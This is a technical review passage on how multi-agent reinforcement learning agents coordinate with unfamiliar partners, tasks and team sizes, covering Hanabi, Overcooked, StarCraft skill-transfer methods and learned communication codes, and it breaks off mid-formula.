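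They added Other-Play to their self-play method for Hanabi and tested it with and without an extra task in which the agent predicts whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. Each row below is an average over 12 agents.

| Training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play method alone | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
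| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely reduced the agents' performance with their training partners. But card prediction, which makes no use of symmetries, helped slightly more with new partners. Hu and colleagues think it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards, which leaves less room for private signals. Shuffling colours also doesn't prevent every private convention. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are ordered.

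Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts, then played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with the self-play agent. To reduce the role of luck, the researchers used each deck once with each agent, dealing it to different people. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

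### A Hanabi agent that works with text

Other-Play deals only with a change of partner, and Hu and colleagues' agents play only two-player Hanabi. The rules are the same for two to five players, but a network with a fixed list of moves can't switch between team sizes. A two-player game has 20 possible moves and a five-player game has 48, mainly because each extra teammate can receive ten different hints.

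The best strategy changes too. The team has eight hint tokens whatever its size, so five players have to use them more carefully than two. Other knowledge carries over. For example, each colour has only one 5, so a player who learns that a card is a 5 should never discard it.

*A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (Sudhakar, Nekoei et al., 2025) introduces R3D2, an agent that can play at every team size. A template turns the game state into text that lists the remaining lives and hints, the stacks on the table, the teammates' cards, the hints so far, and what the player knows about its own hand. Adding a player adds some lines to this text and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. In the standard encoding, which is a long string of bits, an extra hand moves many of the later bits to new positions.

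R3D2 also receives each possible move as text, such as "reveal blue 2" for telling player 2 which cards are blue. TinyBERT, a small language model of which R3D2 uses only two layers, encodes the game state and the move separately, and a recurrent network adds information from earlier turns. In the simplest version of this design, the value of move a in state s is

Q(s, a) = f(s)ᵀ g(a),

where f(s) and g(a) are the two embeddings. The formula multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. R3D2 keeps the multiplication but passes the products through further layers. One part estimates how good the situation is, another how much this particular move would help, and their sum is the value of the move.

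A hint to a fifth player may be new to R3D2, but it is described in familiar words, so the network doesn't need a separate output for it. MaskMA similarly scores an attack from the features of its target. MARL-GPT lacked this advantage when it faced a seventh enemy.

Sudhakar and colleagues used self-play to train separate versions of R3D2 for two, three, four and five players. They also trained one version on all four team sizes, with the same total amount of training. They then put agents trained for one team size into games of another size, alongside at least one agent trained for the size in play.

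The agents adapted well to the change, and those trained on larger teams were generally more capable. The version trained on all sizes performed about as well as the specialists. Its best results were in five-player games, while the specialist did better in two-player games. But these tests change both the team size and the partners. The specialists in each team may also have compensated for the newcomers' mistakes, so the results don't show how well five agents trained only on two-player games would play together.

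A control agent read the same text as R3D2 but chose from a fixed list of moves. It transferred less well than R3D2, especially from games with many possible moves to games with few, probably because the same output can stand for different moves in different games. But it also did worse than R3D2 with unfamiliar partners at the team size it had trained on, where each output always stood for the same move. Describing the moves in words therefore seems to help with conventions as well as team size, perhaps because a hint about blue then shares a word with the description of a blue card.

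In two-player games, R3D2 scored about as well with separately trained copies as with itself, although it trained only by self-play and its training did not build in the fact that colours are interchangeable. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes this symmetry easy to learn because changing only the colours in a situation changes only a few words of its description. With three, four and five players, the single-size versions stayed above 15 points in cross-play, while agents trained by ordinary self-play or Other-Play scored well with themselves but poorly with unfamiliar partners.

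R3D2 also worked fairly well with agents from other training methods. Its best partner was an agent trained by off-belief learning, which interprets earlier moves as if a fixed, known policy had made them, so that private signals have little chance to develop. Sudhakar and colleagues then paired each of the two with an ordinary self-play agent, the least flexible partner available, to find out which one was adapting. R3D2 scored higher than the off-belief agent did, both with this partner and with the Other-Play agents. The version of R3D2 trained on all team sizes did even better with unfamiliar algorithms, which is some evidence that varying the team size in training helps with new partners, although these games had only two players.

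An appendix tests the effect of language pre-training by comparing two versions of R3D2 on the two-player game, one starting from TinyBERT's pre-trained weights and one from random weights. The pre-trained version learned from considerably less play. But the language model also had to keep learning during training, and updating it less often slowed progress. The test measures only how fast an agent learns a single game, so it doesn't show that pre-training improved transfer to new partners or team sizes. Most of the skill came from self-play in any case; small language models that Sudhakar and colleagues fine-tuned on recorded Hanabi games averaged only about 10 points.

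### One partner in many kitchens

Researchers usually prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners by training it with a varied population of partners. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent only with a copy of itself and changed the kitchen in every episode, a method they call cross-environment cooperation (CEC). If S is the score of two policies in a task m, population training maximises the average of S(partner, agent, m) over many partners in one task, while CEC maximises the average of S(agent, agent, m) over many tasks.

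They reason that a fixed kitchen rewards memorised routes. An agent can learn to walk to the third cell from the left and press a button without learning that the cell contains onions. If the onions are somewhere else each time, it has to learn to look for them. An agent that responds to where things are should also be less disrupted by a partner who takes an unusual path.

The first test used a small grid where two agents earn a reward for standing on different green squares. In the fixed version, one pair of agents may learn that red goes up and blue goes down, while another pair learns the opposite. CEC agents trained on grids with randomly placed agents and squares, never including the fixed layout. On that layout, they scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner.

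The advantage shrank when Jha and colleagues added a second pair of squares that also earned the reward. On the layout where the other methods had trained, CEC scored 0.404 with unfamiliar partners, ahead of 0.251 for a population method and 0.083 for plain self-play. Adding another equally good solution made agreement harder, as expected from the lever game. The gap was much wider on new layouts, where CEC scored 0.446 and the others scored at most 0.005.

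For Overcooked, they wrote a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five kitchens that most earlier studies used, removes everything else, and places onions, pots, plates and serving points at random, with checks that the cooks can still make soup. CEC trained for 3 billion steps, and so did each of its rivals:

- Independent PPO is plain self-play in one kitchen.
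- Fictitious co-play trains one agent with a population of self-play agents, saved at different stages of their training.
- E3T is a self-play method that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions.

In the five classic kitchens, CEC scored higher with separately trained partners than all three baselines did, although the baselines had trained in those kitchens and CEC had not. In 100 newly generated kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero. Every test of CEC therefore involved both a new partner and a new task, though its training had varied only the task.

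The task changed only modestly, though. The generator reuses the walls of the five classic kitchens, so CEC had already trained on the floor plan of every test kitchen. The recipe, controls and number of cooks also stayed the same. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the specialists were brittle than that CEC can transfer widely.

Another worry is that separate CEC runs might do well together only because they all learned the same habit, such as always walking clockwise. Jha and colleagues checked this by pairing agents trained with different algorithms, and CEC still did well. They also show that two self-play agents struggled to work together after learning to circle one kitchen in opposite directions, while a CEC agent could cook with either.

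Eighty people then played in two of the classic kitchens, 40 in each. They scored more with CEC than with plain self-play or fictitious co-play, but less than with E3T, which had trained in those kitchens. Even so, they rated CEC higher on enjoyment, adaptability and other qualities, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues think it learned to get out of the way as a general norm. This makes it pleasant to play with, but the team can deliver fewer soups as a result, especially if the human has a poor plan.

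Extra training in a single kitchen raised CEC's score there but made it worse in others. Combining E3T's random partners with CEC's changing kitchens worked surprisingly badly. The combined method scored 28 points in the classic kitchens, compared with 131 for CEC alone. In the new kitchens it scored 58, above the 42 that CEC scored after extra training in a single kitchen. Its training rewards were half as high as CEC's, and Jha and colleagues suspect that it needs a larger network and more training time.

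CEC also needed a network with memory. Without it, CEC couldn't earn a positive reward even on the small grid. Some of what looks like a general norm may therefore be the agent adjusting to its partner during an episode.

### Learning a partner's habits during play

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model solely to make this adjustment. The model, called the Coordination Transformer, uses recordings of its latest five games with a partner to choose its next action. Its weights stay fixed, so this is context conditioning, which Wang and colleagues call in-context adaptation. Training and testing use the same kitchen, and only the partner changes.

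To create partners with different habits, Wang and colleagues gave each one a hidden reward on top of the normal one. Some lost points for standing still, for example, and others for picking up dishes. For each partner they trained a best response, an agent that had learned to work well with that partner in particular. CooT learned from 36 such pairs. It receives several games between a partner and its best response, plus an unrelated situation s from the recordings, and has to predict the best response's action â. Training minimises

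L = −log p(â | s, C),

where C is the set of recorded games. Because s doesn't follow on from the recordings, CooT can't simply continue them and has to work out what kind of partner they show.

CooT played 50 games with each new partner, starting with an empty memory. There were ten partners in each of four kitchens and 15 in a fifth. The table gives the average scores of CooT and two baselines, with 20 points per soup. Behaviour cloning copies the same best responses without seeing earlier games. HSP, the method that supplied CooT's training partners, uses reinforcement learning to train one agent with a population of partners. The last column compares CooT with an agent trained for that specific partner.

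| Kitchen | Behaviour cloning | HSP | CooT | CooT as a share of the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26 | 41 | 38 | 47% |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9 | 29 | 46 | 50% |
| Counter Circuit | 11 | 21 | 28 | 30% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 109 | 134 | 129 | 62% |
| Bothway Coordination | 99 | 55 | 102 | 96% |
| Average | 51 | 56 | 69 | 57% |

About three quarters of CooT's average lead over HSP comes from Bothway Coordination, where behaviour cloning does almost as well as CooT with no memory of the partner. Good demonstrations probably explain the result there. CooT clearly beats both baselines in two kitchens where the cooks depend heavily on each other, Counter Circuit and the ring with several recipes. These results are better evidence of adaptation, though in Counter Circuit CooT reached less than a third of what a familiar partner could achieve.

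Other ways of adapting did worse. Fine-tuning HSP on the test games left its average score at 56. PACE, which compresses earlier games into a summary and tries to match the partner to one from training, averaged 36. Wang and colleagues suspect that the summary loses important details and misleads the agent when a partner is unlike any from training.

CooT's scores rose over roughly the first 15 games with a new partner and then held steady, which is more direct evidence that it adapts. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the partner without warning, and CooT took one to six games to reach its usual score with the new one. It performed worse when it kept more than five games in memory, probably because older games reflected how the pair used to play.

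CooT can also work in a slightly larger team. In a football drill with three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, it controlled one attacker and played with ten pairs of unfamiliar teammates in turn. It scored 2.5 goals per 200 steps, compared with 1.97 for behaviour cloning and 1.46 for HSP. The results varied enough between training runs that the lead over behaviour cloning is uncertain.

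All these partners came from the same generator as the training partners, so they were new but similar in kind. In a harder test with human partners, 36 people played eight rounds in a row of Coordination Ring with each of four agents, without knowing which was which. They averaged 63.5 points with CooT and 53 with the next best agent, which had been trained with a population of varied partners. Half of them chose CooT as their favourite, but their adaptability ratings for the two agents were much closer, at 3.1 and 2.9.

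### New tasks with familiar teammates

Jiang and colleagues use in-context adaptation for the opposite problem, a new task with familiar teammates. Their method, MAICC, draws its examples from a memory of recorded games. All the agents use the same decision network, and they face StarCraft battles with new combinations of units or new foraging tasks in which several agents have to collect food together.

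The agents have to find useful examples even though each observes only part of the battle. During training, one network receives the whole team's observations and learns to describe stretches of play. A second network learns to produce similar descriptions from a single agent's observations. In a new task, each agent uses this second network to look up games that resemble its current situation, and the decision network uses those games as input when choosing an action.

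The memory combines recordings from the training tasks with the team's own games in the new one. In game t of T, the probability of drawing on the old recordings is

βₜ = exp(−λt/T),

where λ sets how quickly it falls. Early on, the agents have little else to go on, and later their own experience is more relevant. The lookup also favours games with a high team score and a high estimate of the agent's own contribution, so that an agent doesn't copy a teammate who did nothing while the others won.

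Jiang and colleagues ran 50 tests in each of six settings, using tasks the models hadn't trained on. MAICC improved faster than two single-agent methods of in-context learning and outperformed two multi-agent methods that don't adapt during play, including the multi-agent decision transformer. In the most varied setting, which mixed all three StarCraft races, it finished with an average return of 14.5 using both the old recordings and the new games, compared with 11.2 using only the recordings and 12.2 using only the new games.

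The new battles came from the same distribution as the training battles, so they test unfamiliar combinations within one game. The test also doesn't show how MAICC would work with an unfamiliar partner, because the whole team shares a network and adapts together. CooT was tested with new partners, but not in new kitchens.

### Drivers with different habits

Language models might need these methods less, because they are trained on much of the same text and so share the kind of background that Hu and colleagues excluded from the lever game. Copies of one model share even more, and are likely to make the same choice when several would work. But developers often fine-tune a model for a particular job, which can change these shared defaults.

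*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) includes a small experiment on learned conventions. Two language models drove cars that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Both were versions of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already old when the report came out. One had learned from examples of American driving, where cars pull over to the right, and the other from Indian driving, where they pull over to the left. GPT-4 wrote the examples and people checked them. During the test, a vision model described each scene to both drivers, which then chose their actions.

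The base models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 runs, compared with 31 of 40 for the fine-tuned pair. Each fine-tuned driver behaved correctly by its own country's standards, and the failures came from pairing them. The base models probably agreed because they had the same defaults, and fine-tuning gave each driver a different one. If so, specialisation can erode shared defaults that nobody designed and that developers may not notice until two specialised models interact. Testing either driver alone, or with a copy of itself, wouldn't reveal the problem.

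Chance can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but with only 40 runs the exact rates are uncertain. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be from about 1% to 17% for the base models and from about 62% to 89% for the fine-tuned pair. The experiment covers only one old model, one kind of traffic situation and one pair of conventions, which the researchers chose because the two conflict.

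The comparison also lacks a control in which two drivers are fine-tuned separately on American examples. This would show whether fine-tuning itself causes failures or only fine-tuning on different conventions. If that pair cleared the road as reliably as the base models, fine-tuning would be harmless as long as everyone used the same convention, and could help by making the convention explicit.

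## Skills and roles learned from many tasks

MARL-GPT, CooT and MAICC all try to carry a whole policy into a new task. Other research breaks the policy into skills, which are reusable pieces of behaviour, because two tasks may need different overall plans but still share parts of them. Marines that can concentrate their fire, spread out and fall back when hurt can use these skills in a battle of any size, though in a different order. In a new task, the agents only have to choose among skills they already have.

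### How a network finds skills in recordings

*Discovering Generalizable Multi-Agent Coordination Skills from Multi-Task Offline Data* (Zhang et al., 2023) introduced ODIS, which learns skills from recordings of a few tasks and uses them in others without further play. ODIS has two training stages, and in the first, a pair of networks finds the skills without anyone labeling them in advance.

The encoder looks at a moment of recorded play from a global view and gives each agent a short code z, its latent skill ("latent" because the recordings don't contain it). The decoder receives z and the agent's own observation o, and has to reproduce the recorded action a. In the standard form of this design, the variational autoencoder, training minimises

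L = −E[log p(a | o, z)] + β · KL(q(z | s, a) ‖ p(z)),

where q is the encoder, s is the full state and p(z) is a simple default distribution. The first term is the decoder's error. The second measures how far the codes stray from the default, which limits how much information they can hold. Without this limit, the encoder could write the action itself into the code, and z would be just another name for "step left". With it, the code tends to hold what the observation leaves open, such as whether a marine with two enemies in range is joining an attack or covering a retreat.

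The encoder cannot be used during play because it needs a global view and the action that the agent has yet to choose. In the second stage, ODIS therefore trains a selector, which picks a skill based on the agent's own observations and learns to prefer skills that lead to a high team reward. ODIS then applies the selector and decoder to the new task unchanged. It builds on UPDeT, in which each enemy has its own item in the input, so the same skill can lead to an attack on enemy 2 in a small battle and on enemy 9 in a large one.

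### Common and task-specific skills

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation* that ODIS neglects how a battle develops over time and what is specific to each task. Their method, HiSSD, gives every agent two codes at each time step, a common skill c and a task-specific skill z.

A planner computes the common skill from the agent's own observation. During training, a second network, f, has to predict the next state of the whole battle, s′, from the common skills of all the agents. Training maximises

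exp[(r + γV(next) − V(now)) / α] · log f(s′ | c),

where r is the reward, V estimates the reward still to come, and α controls how strongly the weights differ. If a recorded step left the team better off than V had predicted, the exponential is large and the step counts for more, while a blunder counts for little. The common skill therefore comes to describe joint behaviour that worked.

The task-specific skill comes from contrastive learning. An encoder learns to give two agents' observations similar codes if they come from the same task and different codes if they don't. An agent can then infer what kind of battle it is in from its own observations. The action decoder receives the observation and both codes, and learns to imitate the recorded action.

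Liu and colleagues tested HiSSD on a set of StarCraft battles called Marine-Hard. They trained it on recorded games from three source tasks, in which 3 marines fought 3, 5 fought 6, and 9 fought 10. The expert version of the recordings has 2,000 games per task, and three other versions contain weaker or mixed play. The table shows win rates in seven of the nine unseen battles after training on the expert recordings. The behaviour cloning column gives the better result of two transformer versions for each battle.

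| Unseen battle | Behaviour cloning | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 92% | 95% | 99% |
| 12 against 12 | 71% | 59% | 76% |
| 7 against 8 | 19% | 25% | 35% |
| 8 against 9 | 16% | 20% | 47% |
| 10 against 11 | 45% | 42% | 86% |
| 10 against 12 | 1% | 2% | 15% |
| 13 against 15 | 0% | 2% | 1% |

With expert recordings, ODIS averaged 47.5% across all nine unseen battles and behaviour cloning averaged 46.8%, so ODIS's skills made almost no difference. They helped more with recordings of a mediocre policy, where ODIS averaged 34.5% and cloning 25.6%. This makes sense because a selector can favour the better behaviours in the recordings, while cloning copies good and bad alike.

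HiSSD's common skills matter mainly for transfer, at least with expert recordings. Removing them lowered the average from 61 to 46% in unseen battles but only from 85 to 81% in the source tasks. With recordings from the mediocre policy's own training, the loss in unseen battles was only about four points. The evidence for task-specific skills is less direct, because the ablation table has no version without them. It does include a version trained with an alternative objective that didn't contrast tasks with one another, which cut the average in unseen battles to 53%.

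Plots of the learned codes suggest one reason marine skills transfer between team sizes. HiSSD's task-specific codes for different battles move closer together as a game goes on. Liu and colleagues attribute this to units dying, which gradually breaks a large battle down into smaller ones.

### A strong result without skills

HiSSD's lead over ODIS doesn't prove that skills are the best way to transfer coordination. In *STAIRS-Former*, Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) trained a network with no latent skills on the same sets of tasks and reran the older methods for comparison. They had noticed that HiSSD's single-layer transformer spread its attention almost evenly over all units, so it barely distinguished an enemy about to fire from one far away.

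Their own transformer is deeper and has two memories, one updated at every step and one at longer intervals. It also hides random units during training, much as MaskMA does. The table shows win rates in unseen battles, averaged across all four kinds of recording. The Marine-Easy battles have equal numbers of marines on both sides, and the Stalker-Zealot battles mix two types of unit. UPDeT-m is a version of UPDeT trained on recordings.

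| Method | Latent skills? | Marine-Easy | Marine-Hard | Stalker-Zealot | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPDeT-m | No | 29.9% | 21.1% | 13.7% | 21.6% |
| ODIS | Yes | 42.5% | 31.8% | 22.5% | 32.3% |
| HiSSD | Yes | 79.8% | 52.7% | 31.5% | 54.7% |
| STAIRS-Former | No | 86.7% | 57.0% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| STAIRS-Former without its three additions | No | 79.7% | 40.1% | 39.7% | 53.2% |

The methods without skills range from 22 to 64%, so other design choices matter a great deal. Even without the deeper attention, longer memory and hidden units, Jeon and colleagues' network does about as well as HiSSD. The network's training combines value estimates with imitation of the recorded actions. UPDeT-m is trained with a different objective, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

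In the rerun, ODIS's average with expert recordings in the unseen Marine-Hard battles fell to about 31%, from 47.5% in Liu and colleagues' tests, while HiSSD's stayed at about 62%. Liu and colleagues reported the best policy from each training run, while Jeon and colleagues reported the final one. Reporting the best policy favors a method whose results fluctuate during training, which may be why ODIS looked stronger in the earlier tests.

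A simulated running robot, the HalfCheetah, provides better evidence for skills. Liu and colleagues assigned each of its six joints to a separate agent and created new tasks by disabling one agent at a time. They trained on the complete robot and four disabled versions, then tested on the other two. With the back shin disabled, HiSSD scored 3,472 and ODIS 3,218, while three methods without skills scored at most 1,975. All five methods used the same architecture, which removes the main objection to the StarCraft comparison.

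HiSSD also did worse than the best method without skills on three of the five source tasks, so being better overall can't explain its lead on the new task. With the front foot disabled, though, its advantage over that method was only about 6%. Two target tasks on one robot are limited evidence, but the remaining joints have to make up for a missing teammate, which is closer to a new division of work than adding a marine is.

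### Tactics for the whole team

Skills that make sense separately can fail in combination. A marine can help its team by luring enemies away while the others shoot, but if every marine acts as the lure, none are left to shoot. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Transfer Learning with Level-Adaptive Credit Assignment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had already criticized transfer methods for moving agents' policies to new tasks while ignoring knowledge about coordination.

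Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Level Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a team level to address this. Their method, BiKT, first learns an embedding for each agent's skill from the recordings, as the earlier methods do. It then compresses the combination of skills that the whole team is using, such as one lure and two shooters, into a single embedding, which Zhang and colleagues call a tactic. BiKT builds a codebook of these tactics.

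A codebook is a list of learned vectors. In the usual design, the network replaces each new embedding with the nearest vector on the list, so "one lure, two shooters" and "one lure, three shooters" could become the same tactic. During play, BiKT's decision transformer infers skills and tactics in sequence and uses both to choose actions. The tactic helps an agent choose to shoot when a teammate is already the lure, even if luring looks equally good from the agent's own position.

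Zhang and colleagues report strong zero-shot results on unseen tasks in StarCraft and in MPE, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds with moving particles. Jeon and colleagues' three additions raised the average of a network without skills or tactics by almost 11 points, so a comparison has to remove only the team level to measure how much the tactics contribute.

Another limit of the codebook is that it steers the team towards combinations that occurred in the recordings. This prevents many senseless ones, but a new task may need a combination that no recorded team used. *Variational Offline Multi-agent Skill Discovery* (Chen, Ganguly and colleagues, 2024) transfers whole coordinated patterns, which has the same weakness if a new task requires a different pattern.

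### From skills to roles

A skill may last only a moment, while a role can last for a whole task. One way to connect them is to treat a role as a tendency to choose certain skills. For example, a scout mostly looks ahead, reports and waits, and a carrier mostly lifts, walks in step and sets things down. An agent can change roles if it can choose freely among all these skills, but not if training ties it to one set.

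M3, a modular pre-training method by Meng and colleagues, splits the network's code for an agent's past behaviour into a part that all agents share and a part specific to that agent. The shared part is combined with a description of the task and goes through a codebook, while the specific part distinguishes one agent's role from another's. Meng and colleagues worry that a fully shared policy would make all agents behave alike. They give the example of a football team whose players all want to win but play in different positions.

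Their theoretical analysis assumes that the tasks differ only in their rewards, so actions have the same effects in each. Even a change in team size breaks this assumption. *Learning and Planning Multi-Agent Tasks via an MoE-Based World Model* reports that the effects of actions are very similar within groups of tasks, such as opening and closing a door, but differ greatly between opening a door and catching an object.

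Fixed roles cause trouble when the new task divides the work differently. Suppose that three robots have learned to carry a table through a building. Two always carry, and the third always walks ahead, checks each doorway for a step and reports what it finds. In the new task, there are only two robots, and the table takes both of them to lift. If one keeps the scout's role, the table never leaves the floor. If both are carriers, they trip on the first step. One robot has to combine the two roles:

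| Moment | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Did the old team do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the room | Carry | Carry | Yes |
| Before the doorway | Set down | Set down | Only at the end of the job |
| At the doorway | Check for a step | Wait by the table | No, the carriers kept walking |
| Going through | Carry, stepping up | Carry, stepping up | Yes, after the scout's report |

Every skill needed to move the table was already in the recordings. But the robots have to set the table down at an unusual time, and the second robot has to predict that its partner will come back. A codebook of tactics would contain "one checks while two carry" but not "one checks while one waits". So the robots need to reuse the skills without the old team's way of combining them, which is the hardest case for a method that learned both from the same recordings.

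Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, deal with a similar problem when every agent trains its own separate network. If three agents trained together and a new task has five, it isn't clear which of the three networks each agent should use. ADAPT doesn't give an agent one network for the whole task. At every step, all the source networks look at the agent's observation and propose an action, and the agent follows the proposal with the highest score on an index called FINE:

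Fₜ = max Qₜ(oₜ, a) / max Q₀(o₀, a).

The numerator is the network's estimate of the reward still to come if the agent takes the best action now, and the denominator is the same network's estimate at the start. In the table example, suppose the carrier's network started with an estimate of 20 and now gives 12, while the scout's started with 10 and now gives 8. The scores are 0.6 and 0.8, so the robot follows the scout's proposal even though the carrier's estimate is higher. Dividing by the first estimate corrects for a network whose estimates are all too high.

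The rule lets one agent act as a carrier at one moment and a scout at the next. Zhang and colleagues tested ADAPT in StarCraft and MPE, and report better zero-shot results than methods that use information from the whole team during training. However, each agent applies the rule by itself, so if both robots reach the doorway with similar observations, both may act as scouts and leave the table behind. *TACTIC* describes a method for deciding which teammates need to coordinate in a given task. It learns patterns from the agents' past behaviour and uses them to build a sparse network of links between teammates.

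### How new are the new tasks?

Most of the StarCraft tests don't vary the roles. Jeon and colleagues note that in the three main sets of tasks, the battles differ in the number of units but not in their types. In Marine-Easy, agents train in teams of 3, 5 and 10 and are tested in teams of 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12, so five of the seven new team sizes fall between sizes used in training.

The same tactics work in most of these battles. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) tracks a few skills from task to task using a method called COMAD. Its agents learned to concentrate their fire in battles of five marines against six, and won about 60% of them. When they moved on to seven against eight, the earlier skills gave them a head start, and their win rate passed 40%. They also learned a new positioning skill, which improved how they spread out in the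 earlier task.

Concentrating fire is useful teamwork but may require little knowledge of teammates. If every marine shoots the weakest enemy in range, marines standing close together will pick the same target without considering one another. This rule works for teams of almost any size, as long as all the marines follow it, which they normally do when they share one network.

Results get worse when the team is outnumbered by more than one, which never happens in the Marine-Hard source tasks. In Jeon and colleagues' rerun with expert recordings, HiSSD won 81% of battles with 10 marines against 11, but 11% with 10 against 12 and under 3% with 13 against 15. Battles with two extra enemies may require a different plan, or they may just be very hard. Testing a policy trained directly on those battles would help distinguish these explanations.

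The Stalker-Zealot set comes closer to testing a change of roles because stalkers shoot from a distance and zealots fight at close range. A new mix of units can hurt performance badly, but it doesn't always. Trained on expert recordings, HiSSD won 89% of unseen battles with three stalkers and four zealots a side, but only 19% with one stalker and five zealots, although the latter results varied widely between training runs. It won 73% with four stalkers and three zealots, even though zealots had outnumbered stalkers in every source task.

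SMACv2 has more varied battles, but its "unseen" tasks are barely harder than the training tasks. HiSSD averaged 25.1% on the training tasks and 24.1% on the unseen ones, while STAIRS-Former averaged 31.0% and 30.0%. The low scores reflect weak play overall more than a failure to transfer.

Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, vary more than team size. They built 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks in four environments: a robot warehouse, a foraging game, a StarCraft-like battle game and Connector, in which agents on a grid have to link up points without blocking each other. The tasks within an environment differ in properties such as the layout of the shelves and how crowded the grid is. Averaged over three training methods, models trained on several tasks did better on new ones than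 models trained on a single task:

| Environment | Score on new tasks, relative to single-task training |
|---|---|
| Robot warehouse | 5.4 times |
| StarCraft-like battles | 3.2 times |
| Connector | 2.9 times |
| Foraging | 1.3 times |

Adding tasks also adds data, so Hidaoui and colleagues tested the effect of data alone. In the warehouse, more recordings of the same tasks improved scores on those tasks but had little effect on new ones. Adding tasks improved scores on new tasks, even though the average score on the training tasks fell. Larger networks, up to 13 million parameters, scored better on both training and new tasks.

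These models have no separate skill codes and are not given the task's identity, yet they switch strategies, exploring in some tasks and avoiding congestion in others. Training on varied tasks may therefore produce reusable behaviours without a special mechanism for finding them. But the models choose the agents' actions one after another, using the whole team's observations and the actions already chosen, so their scores don't show whether agents that act only on their own observations, as HiSSD's do, would coordinate as well.

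Every test here also stays within one kind of environment. Warehouse robots, for example, move only to another warehouse. *Multi-Task Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Skill Graphs* (2025) aims for broader transfer, with a method that can reuse skills from tasks that have no attributes in common. A harder test of transfer would keep the environment and change which agent does what, as in the two-robot example. None of the StarCraft sets requires one agent to take over parts of two roles that different agents had in the recordings.

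## Communication that works beyond the team that learned it

If two robots both leave the table to check a doorway, one message about who will check would solve the problem, as long as both understand it. Agents can develop a shared code in training, or they can use a language they already share, as language models do. A code developed in training usually works only for the team and tasks that produced it. Natural language works across many more teams and tasks, but language models that understand each other's sentences still often fail to coordinate.

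### How agents learn a code

Suppose the front robot can see whether there is a step in the doorway and the rear robot can't. The front robot's network turns its observation into a message m, a short list of numbers. The rear robot's network takes m and its own observation as input and chooses an action. Nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers, and they are noise at the start of training.

Training then adjusts both networks after each batch of attempts. If θ stands for the weights that produce the message and J for the team's expected reward, the adjustment that runs through the message follows the gradient

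∂J/∂θ = ∂J/∂m · ∂m/∂θ.

The first factor is how a small change in the message would affect the reward, which depends on what the rear robot's network does with the message. The second is how the front robot's weights affect the message. Because of the first factor, the front robot learns to send whatever this particular partner can use, and the partner is meanwhile adapting to this particular robot's messages.

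In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wittner (2026) credits this approach to CommNet, a network by Sukhbaatar and colleagues in which every agent sends signals to every other. Foerster and colleagues adapted it to channels that carry only discrete symbols. Their agents exchange continuous numbers during training, so that gradients can pass through the channel, and switch to discrete symbols during execution. After comparing 29 publications, Wittner concludes that no communication method is best for every problem.

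Now suppose that the robots' radio carries only a 0 or a 1. Two codes work equally well:

| | Rear robot reads 1 as "step" | Rear robot reads 0 as "step" |
|---|---|---|
| Front robot sends 1 for a step | Always right | Always wrong |
| Front robot sends 0 for a step | Always wrong | Always right |

Each training run settles on one code by chance, as with swerving left or right or the meaning of a Hanabi hint, so robots from different runs share a code only half the time. When they don't, the rear robot steps up on flat floor and trips on every step. Robots from different runs therefore handle 50% of doorways correctly on average. If half the doorways have steps, the rear robot could do as well by ignoring the radio and guessing.

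Larger codes are no better. With k equally likely situations and k symbols, there are k! possible codes, so four situations allow 24. A receiver from another run will read one message in k correctly on average, which is again the same as guessing. Other-Play can't help either, because the symbols are interchangeable, so it shuffles them in every game and the agents learn to ignore the radio.

The code is also specific to its task. It has symbols for a step and for flat floor, but none for a locked door.

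### One code for several tasks

Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, try to loosen the tie to a single task. Their method, Multi-task Communication Skills (MCS), trains one code on several tasks at once, even if the tasks differ in the number of agents, what they observe and what they can do. In a StarCraft battle, a marine's message goes through four steps:

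1. **Encoding.** The marine's observation is a table with one row for each unit and 16 numbers per row, such as distance, health and unit type. A transformer processes the rows, averages them and compresses the result into a message of 10 numbers. A bigger battle adds rows, but the message stays the same length.
2. **Pruning.** A small network compares the sender's message with the receiver's own and gives the link between them a score from 0 to 1. If the score is no higher than a set threshold, the receiver gets nothing. Otherwise MCS multiplies the message by the score, so less important messages have less influence.
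3. **Combining.** A recurrent network reads the remaining messages one after another, and MCS averages its internal states. The result has the same length whether the marine has two teammates or nine.
4. **Acting.** The receiver uses the combined message to decide which rows of its own observation to attend to. A message could, for example, direct its attention to an enemy that a teammate is about to attack. The final layer can handle different numbers of actions, as in UPDeT.

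All the agents in all the tasks share these networks, and MCS trains them together by reinforcement learning. During training, an extra network q also tries to predict the senders' actions from their messages. Training maximises

(reinforcement learning objective) + β · E[log q(a | m)],

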